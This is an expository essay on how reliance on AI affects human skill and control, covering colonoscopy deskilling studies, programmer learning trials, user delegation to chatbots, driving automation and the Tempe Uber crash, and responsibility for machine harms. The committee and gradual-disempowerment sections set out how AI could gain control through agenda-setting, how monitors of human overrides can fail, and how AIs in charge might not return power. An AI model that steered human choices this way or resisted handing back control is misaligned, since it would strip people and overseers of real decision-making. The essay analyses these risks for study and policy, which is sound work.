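The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

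The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who used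 it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. The low figure could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, much as people supervising a self-driving car can stop paying attention. If so, the doctors had acquired a habit of relying on AI, which they might lose after the AI was gone.

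*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth. For the Polish study, the last two columns cover the same months.

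| Doctors | Growths counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. However, the result for experienced doctors does not rule out a fall of up to about a quarter in their odds of finding a polyp, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. If so, doctors would recover during an outage lasting months, but not in time for the patients they examined on the first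 day.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Beginners may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

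### Beginners who never learn the skill

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers learning Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant, and the others had only web search and documentation. According to the blog Engineer's Codex, the AI group did not finish the coding tasks significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest for debugging, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

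InfoQ (2026) reports on a trial in which people learned less from the same tasks when they had AI. Participants who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been less interested or less able from the start. The trial does not show whether the people who had AI would have caught up later.

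Research on students has similar limits. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates who were learning React, a tool for building websites. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but struggling students may have turned to AI more often. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had lower neural engagement than those who wrote without AI, but this does not establish that they became worse writers.

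The effect on learning also depends on the chatbot's design. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, limits the claim in its title to AI without guardrails. A chatbot may leave the student no work to do if it gives answers instead of hints. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the results of controlled studies vary substantially with how the AI interacts with the learner, and proposes experiments that compare answers, hints and feedback.

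Longer records could help show whether the effects last. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Because someone who uses AI to practise can produce the same work with it as someone who uses it to avoid practising, Yao linked the users to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who practise with AI and excluding people who use it instead of practising. But nobody assigned the users to either habit, and elite competitors are unusual learners.

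Fan concludes that existing data cannot settle whether AI erodes skill across a population. Companies' records mostly show people using expertise they already have, and cannot show whether those people are becoming more able to work alone.

### Letting AI make personal choices

People can also rely on AI to interpret their lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or in which users delegated moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Some people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to use them word for word. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

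Only about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. There was evidence of actual distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of users acting against their own values in 0.018 percent. These figures probably understate the harm, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. The risk was at least moderate in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development.

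The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also counted what happened in single conversations and did not measure people's abilities, so it cannot show how many people have lost the ability to manage alone. Someone who asks AI to write a difficult letter may still be able to write one.

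Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk, so a company that trains its models on approval could encourage reliance without intending to. Among conversations that received feedback, the share with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

### How a committee loses control of its decisions

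A group can lose control of a decision even if its members still vote on it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They ask which coalitions are "decisive", meaning that their members' agreement settles the matter, and how many people and AIs the smallest such coalitions contain.

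Suppose five people on a town committee choose projects by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so there are ten possible groups of three that can win. People could lose influence if the town automated some decisions, such as letting software approve small grants without a vote, or if AIs joined the committee. With two AI members added, a majority would be four out of seven, and only five of the 35 possible groups of four would be entirely human. The people would still win whenever four of them agreed, but if they split three to two, the AIs could decide the result by voting together.

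Moon and Boudreaux call the remaining route "agenda control". AI has no vote, but it influences which options people see. Suppose the committee must choose between a library, a clinic and a road, and its members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Clinic | Road |
| Two | Clinic | Road | Library |
| One | Road | Library | Clinic |

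An AI reduces the three projects to a shortlist of two, and the committee votes.

| Shortlist | Result |
|---|---|
| Library and clinic | Library wins 3–2 |
| Clinic and road | Clinic wins 4–1 |
| Road and library | Road wins 3–2 |

The AI can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the shortlist, even though every member votes honestly. Few committees disagree in such a neat circle, but the danger exists without one. If all five members would have preferred a swimming pool, the pool cannot win if the AI leaves it off the list, and they may never learn that it was possible. A human clerk has the same power, but one AI product could draw up shortlists for thousands of committees and leave out the same kind of project every time.

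In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. He stresses how these measures change over time, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can together leave no person really deciding anything.

However, overrides may fall either because people have stopped checking or because the AI has improved. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone rejects it, much as Wiles and colleagues planted errors in managers' documents. Counting overrides would also miss the shortlist problem, since the committee has no recommendation to reject. Somebody would have to examine the projects the AI left out.

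In the model, the erosion ends when a single smallest coalition decides everything. A human dictatorship would also fit that description, so the coalition's membership matters as well as its size. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover from an end state in which AIs are in charge: the AIs would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be difficult.

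Loss of skill could go unnoticed for years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that the routine jobs junior programmers used to learn from are the easiest to automate. A beginner whose training suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035, so a firm might discover only then that too few of its staff could check the machines' work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would measure such effects for each new AI model.

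### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to whole societies. It describes a loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover or a deliberate handover. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
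2. As AI becomes more capable, it outcompetes people in these roles.
3. Institutions that replace people gain an advantage over those that do not.
4. As institutions need people less, people lose the means to make them serve human interests.

A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If machines can do their work, the employer can ignore the strike, even if every machine obeys its owner perfectly. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win through efficiency but their human members no longer act on their own values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

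One objection is that societies already look after people whose work they do not need. Retired people receive pensions and healthcare, and children receive an education. But retired people can vote, and both groups have relatives who work and pay taxes, so their treatment does not show that a society would go on supporting everyone if it needed nobody's work. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most citizens. Some are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for people's taxes, though Norway still needs its people's work.

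A stronger objection is that people would still own the machines and could use aligned AI to protect their interests. An honest AI adviser could warn them that they were losing influence. This would help, but ownership is worth something only while courts and police enforce it, and many people own little. A warning may not be enough either, because each company might profit from replacing its workers even if all companies would be better off in a society where people still had wages and influence. Governments can solve such problems with taxes and regulation if they act while voters and workers can still make them.

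Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give people time to respond, but people may become less able to respond during that time. If the public waits for conclusive evidence, it could lose much of its bargaining power before the evidence arrives. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real protection that automation could remove, but their conclusion holds only if votes, property and law fail to replace it. That probably depends on how well these institutions work before people's labour loses its value.

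### When dependence is harmless

People depend on many things without losing control of their lives. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to survive, but she still decides what to do with her life. She can check that the insulin is working by measuring her blood sugar, and she can usually change supplier. People who depend on electricity also stay in charge of their lives, and everyone notices when it fails. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They have lost a skill, but they can still go where they want.

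Dependence becomes a loss of control when people can no longer notice or correct the machine's mistakes. If a bank's staff forget how to do long division, the bank loses little, because they can check one calculator against another. If they forget how to judge a borrower, they may not notice that their AI is rejecting good borrowers, because those borrowers never get the chance to repay. A second AI system would not help much if it relied on the same underlying model. The bank loses even more control if the AI also decides what counts as a good loan, because the bank no longer sets the goal.

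Occasional practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced. A hospital that wants its doctors to manage without AI should therefore measure how well they do without it.

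## How driving is divided between person and machine

Driving provides good evidence on how to divide a job between a person and a machine, because police, insurers and regulators record crashes. It is also a test of the fear that people who rely on a machine stop noticing its mistakes, since a driver may have only seconds to catch one.

### One trip at each level

The engineering body SAE ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Suppose a woman takes the motorway to visit her sister.

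| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| 1 | The car does one, the woman the other | The woman | The woman |
| 2 | The car does both | The woman | The woman |
| 3 | The car, in set conditions | The car | The woman, when the car alerts her |
| 4 | The car, in set conditions | The car | The car |
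| 5 | The car, on any road | The car | The car |

At Level 1, cruise control might keep a motorway driver's distance from the lorry ahead while she steers. At Level 2, the car also stays in its lane, but she must keep watching in case the lorry sheds its load. At Level 3, she could read until the car reached roadworks and signalled her to take over. At Level 4, she could sleep between junctions, and if she didn't wake for her exit, the car would have to stop safely by itself. A Level 5 car could take her to her destination by any route.

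Level 2 and Level 3 automation can feel alike because the driver's hands may be idle at both, but she may stop watching the road only at Level 3. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, warns that product names such as Autopilot add to the confusion. Its report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), discusses the levels.

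A Level 1 car is used as a tool, because the driver chooses the speed and can turn the system off at any moment. Levels 2 and 3 are closer to a partnership, since the person and the car each rely on the other to do part of the driving. Level 3 depends on the car warning the person before it stops driving, and Klein and colleagues required such a warning of any teammate. A Level 4 car replaces the driver, but people still decide where it goes.

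A level describes what engineers designed a system to do, but people may still do more than the level implies. The Uber car in the NTSB's report was meant to reach Level 4 on mapped routes. Because it was unfinished, an employee had to watch the road constantly, which is a Level 2 driver's job. Waymo's Level 4 taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but the company uses remote assistance, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*.

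### Why watching is harder than driving

A driver who steers has to look at the road to stay on it, but one who only supervises the machine can look away for several minutes and usually nothing happens, so she learns that looking away is safe. Researchers call the result automation complacency. According to the NTSB, they have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and plane crashes, and the agency found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to be less watchful when the machine is better.

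This can cancel the benefit of better engineering. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 95, so five cause crashes. If engineers then reduce the mistakes to ten, but the supervisor has grown used to a reliable machine and catches only half, there are still five crashes a year.

A supervisor who does notice a problem also needs time to take over. About 19 minutes before the Uber crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is a poor guide to how long people need in general, because it is a single case and she was alerted exactly when to act. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car would cover 90 metres in that time. With the braking power that police measured for the Uber car, it would need another 50 metres to stop, so a first alert 100 metres from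 a stationary lorry would come too late.

A driver taking over from the machine has to work out what is wrong as well as take hold of the wheel. Someone who had been steering all along would already know where the other cars are.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the NTSB found nothing that would have blocked her view of Herzberg.

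The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path that would cross the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as driving along the next lane |
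| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

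Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour). She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept losing track of where she was going because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the system to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings, and the operators said they routinely saw them.

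Uber built in the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for hard braking, the system first waited to check the hazard or let the operator take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. If the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber was relying on Vasquez for emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be of any use.

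While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console instead of watching the road. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Records show that a television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging app on one phone while the programme played on another, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

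The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time. So Vasquez's inattention probably made the difference between a near miss and a death. But Uber had also removed other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg:

- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.
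- Uber had carried two operators in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. This let it put more cars on the road.
- A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Volvo had a stake in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same car model on a track and found that it either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

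Uber's later changes suggest that these safeguards had been practical all along. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and brought back the second operator. It had also installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

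The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

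### Cars that help a driver

The Tempe car was a prototype, but drivers of ordinary Level 2 cars face the same task of watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of such cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Two crashes cannot show whether Level 2 systems prevent more accidents than they cause, so researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared cars with and without these systems.

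The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats."

According to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, BMW and Mini cars with automatic emergency braking had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, had 25 percent fewer. Adding a system that steers to keep the car in its lane made almost no further difference. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had a 49 percent lower rate of front-to-rear crashes, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had a 54 percent lower rate.

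Edmunds adds that cars with partial automation had even larger reductions in crash rates, but IIHS concluded that the automation itself brought no additional benefit. Both findings can be true, because cars with the most expensive package may also have other equipment or more careful owners.

*IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes* points out that neither the insurance data nor the police reports used in these studies record whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The researchers could therefore compare cars with and without the system, but not journeys with it on and off. Suppose drivers used lane-keeping for a fifth of their miles and it prevented half the crashes on those miles. If every mile were equally risky, their total crashes would fall by only a tenth, which researchers could easily miss. The studies are evidence against a large overall benefit, but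 they cannot rule out a useful one on motorways, or a small increase in danger.

In 2018, IIHS reported on an analysis of insurance losses for the Tesla Model S. The analysis found benefits from the car's combined crash-avoidance features, but adding Autopilot lowered only collision claims. Tesla has changed its software many times since, so the results are weak evidence about its current cars.

### Cars with no driver

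The evidence for Waymo's driverless taxis is much stronger. The company's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It sorts crashes into 11 types and bases its human benchmark on state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. According to Human Progress's summary, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists.

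Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent check matters. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Their study is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

The main difficulty was that companies must report even tiny bumps involving automated cars, while people often don't report real crashes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded 78 percent of the incidents in their final sample as too minor. That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes, including doubtful cases.

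| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| With injuries | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
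| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result doesn't depend much on how the researchers judged borderline cases. If they had missed half of Waymo's actual crashes, its crash rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to support any conclusion. Three cyclist crashes are too few to contradict Waymo's own finding.

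Waymo's advantage also seems to vary between cities. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Differences in police records may explain much of this gap. Injury crashes made up 53 percent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29 percent in Phoenix, which is consistent with San Francisco recording a smaller share of its minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 76 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

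Waymo's injury figures are also lower because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That benefits the public, but it does not show that the cars drive better.

The absence of deaths shows very little. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none by luck.

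More recent figures cover more miles, but they come from Waymo itself and have not been peer-reviewed. According to EVwire's *Waymo safety update*, Waymo says its cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 48.

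The choice of benchmark matters for these serious crashes. In earlier figures, Waymo put the human rate at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If it had compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the cars' advantage would have looked smaller. All the benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes them the right comparison for deciding whether a typical taxi ride or car journey would be safer without a human driver, but not for deciding whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

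### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car can cause trouble without hitting anything. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to Waymo cars that have passed school buses, parked in bike lanes and blocked emergency vehicles. If a driverless taxi delays an ambulance, a patient might die, but crash statistics would not include the death.

Streetsblog also reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars. The studies count crashes per mile, but passengers care about the risk of a whole trip. Accounting for the empty driving makes little difference, because even if every trip needed 15 percent more miles in total, Waymo would still have about 63 percent fewer crashes per trip. Traffic could grow much more if cheap taxis drew people away from buses and trains, which Streetsblog says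 are far safer than cars with or without drivers.

Waymo's record does not show how safe other companies' cars are either. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis until 2023, when one dragged a woman who had been thrown into its path. The study by Teoh and colleagues included 41 crashes involving Cruise cars operating without a driver, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate. Other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Even the independent study of Waymo relied on mileage that Waymo chose to release.

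### Which division works best, and where

For ordinary cars, the evidence best supports having a person drive with a machine ready to brake. The roles were reversed in the Tempe car, where the machine drove and a person was supposed to step in. Automatic braking is better suited to the backup role because a person's attention can drift when nothing happens for an hour. People who already have a Level 2 car can still use its automation for comfort, but they have little reason to think that the automated steering makes them safer.

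On the city streets Waymo already serves, the evidence suggests that its driverless cars are safer than typical human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Harkey similarly calls them safer "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. They also had no mileage by weather, and 62 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on dry roads, so their results are almost no help in judging the safety of a driverless motorway trip through snow.

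Level 3 is the hardest arrangement to judge, since neither the insurers' studies of partial automation nor the Waymo comparisons cover it. In principle it improves on Level 2 because people don't have to watch a machine that rarely fails, but they still have to take over at short notice. It would suit a slow traffic jam on a motorway better than an open road, because in three seconds a car travels 30 metres at 10 metres a second and 90 metres at 30 metres a second. To show that Level 3 is safe, a manufacturer would need to publish how often its cars alert drivers to take over, how long drivers take to respond, and what the car does if they don't respond.

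## Who is to blame when person and machine act together

Crash rates can show which way of dividing the driving between person and car is safest, but not who deserves blame for a particular death. Suppose Daniel is on a motorway in a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed but requires him to watch the road. A lorry has broken down in his lane, and a mechanic is kneeling behind it. The car's software mistakes the lorry for an overhead sign, so the car continues at 30 metres a second. Daniel could have seen the lorry from 300 metres, or ten seconds, away, but he is reading a message. He looks up with 40 metres left, brakes too late and kills the mechanic.

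The software learned to recognise vehicles from recorded images before the company sold the car, and nobody wrote a rule for it to classify a lorry as a sign.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Usually, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. A man who carelessly burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division makes sense because the operator can control a device only if he knows what it will do. Matthias thinks it fails for machines that learn. His argument, with one step filled in, runs roughly as follows:

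1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully check what it has learned, so they cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its users often cannot correct it in time, because it has more information than they do or works too fast.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
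5. So for some of the harm that learning machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes to improve. Its makers might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but they could not have predicted this wait.

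Matthias says little about why the machine cannot deserve blame. Robert Sparrow gave a reason in a 2007 argument about autonomous weapons, which *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises. Suppose a weapon that chooses its own targets destroys an ambulance. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not fully control or predict its choices, or the commander, whose orders did not determine them. He also argues that blaming the weapon would make no sense because it cannot suffer from punishment.

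Unpredictability does not always excuse the people involved. In Nyholm's example, someone uses a dangerous device that she knows is run by a randomising program, and she is responsible for the harm even though she could not predict it. Similarly, a commander who sends a weapon into a city with no idea what it will attack is reckless. Sparrow's argument is stronger if the commander had good reason to use the weapon, for example because it had made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

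The gap is smaller in Daniel's case than in Sparrow's. Step 3 does not hold, because Daniel could have recognised the lorry when the car didn't, and he could have braked. Step 2 is only partly true. The company finished training the software before it sold the car, so it could have tested the software on thousands of images of stationary lorries. It may not have been able to foresee this particular mistake, but it could foresee that the software would make some mistakes and that some drivers would look away.

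Matthias doubts that such statistical knowledge is enough, because it gives no guarantee against a particular error. Yet people regularly blame one another on the basis of such knowledge. A builder who throws bricks off a roof deserves blame if he hits someone, even though he did not know whom he would hit or whether he would hit anyone. Blame is harder to assign when the makers took reasonable precautions and the remaining risk was worth taking. Those cases resemble ordinary accidents, for which Matthias accepts that society sometimes blames nobody and shares the cost.

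### Acting under supervision

Nyholm thinks writers see a gap in responsibility partly because they imagine the machine acting alone. He distinguishes kinds of agent by what they can do. The simplest pursues a goal in a limited setting, like a robot that collects objects of a certain shape. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority that can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and defend what it did or change its behaviour. Nyholm argues that people supervise and manage today's automated cars, so harm comes from a joint effort in which people are in charge.

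In Daniel's crash, this means looking at what he and the company each contributed. He started the journey and was supposed to supervise it, while the company designed the software and can update it. But they may disagree about how to divide the responsibility. After one of its test cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted "some responsibility". When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that May, killing the man in the car, Tesla insisted that its customer was "always in control and responsible".

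Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that machines can act under supervision but denies that this makes them collaborators. That matters for whether the car is a partner or a tool, but people would have to answer for Daniel's crash either way. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises the more serious problem that several people may be involved without obviously collaborating. The camera's supplier and the worker who labelled the training images may never have heard of each other or of Daniel. If each made a small and understandable mistake, Nyholm's account helps to identify them but not to determine how much blame any of them deserves.

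### Sharing the risk among everyone who uses the cars

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that a duty to step in is legitimate only if people have a real chance of carrying it out. They write that it would be a form of defamation for the state to blame someone for a death he could not have prevented.

They doubt that anyone could supervise a fully autonomous car for long. According to German figures they cite, cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. If a safer autonomous car had one every 2 million kilometres, a person who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch for about 133 years, on average, to see one. A Level 2 car needs its driver's help far more often, and Daniel had ten seconds to notice the lorry, so it is fair to blame him for not watching.

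Suppose the car had been fully autonomous and Daniel had been entitled to read. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would not blame him personally, since he took the same risk as every other user and was merely unlucky. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate the mechanic's family but might not satisfy their wish to see someone punished. According to Nyholm, John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable target.

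Their view of luck also affects the original Level 2 case. Suppose Daniel's neighbour had read a message for just as long on the same stretch of road an hour earlier, when the lane was clear. Most people would blame Daniel far more. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject the idea that bad luck can turn a small fault into a serious one, so on their view the two men deserve about the same blame. This seems right as a judgement of how carelessly they drove. But Daniel still has duties that his neighbour doesn't, such as facing the mechanic's family and telling the truth about the message.

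### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control requires more than a person who can stop the system. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, meaning whatever people have reason to care about in the situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

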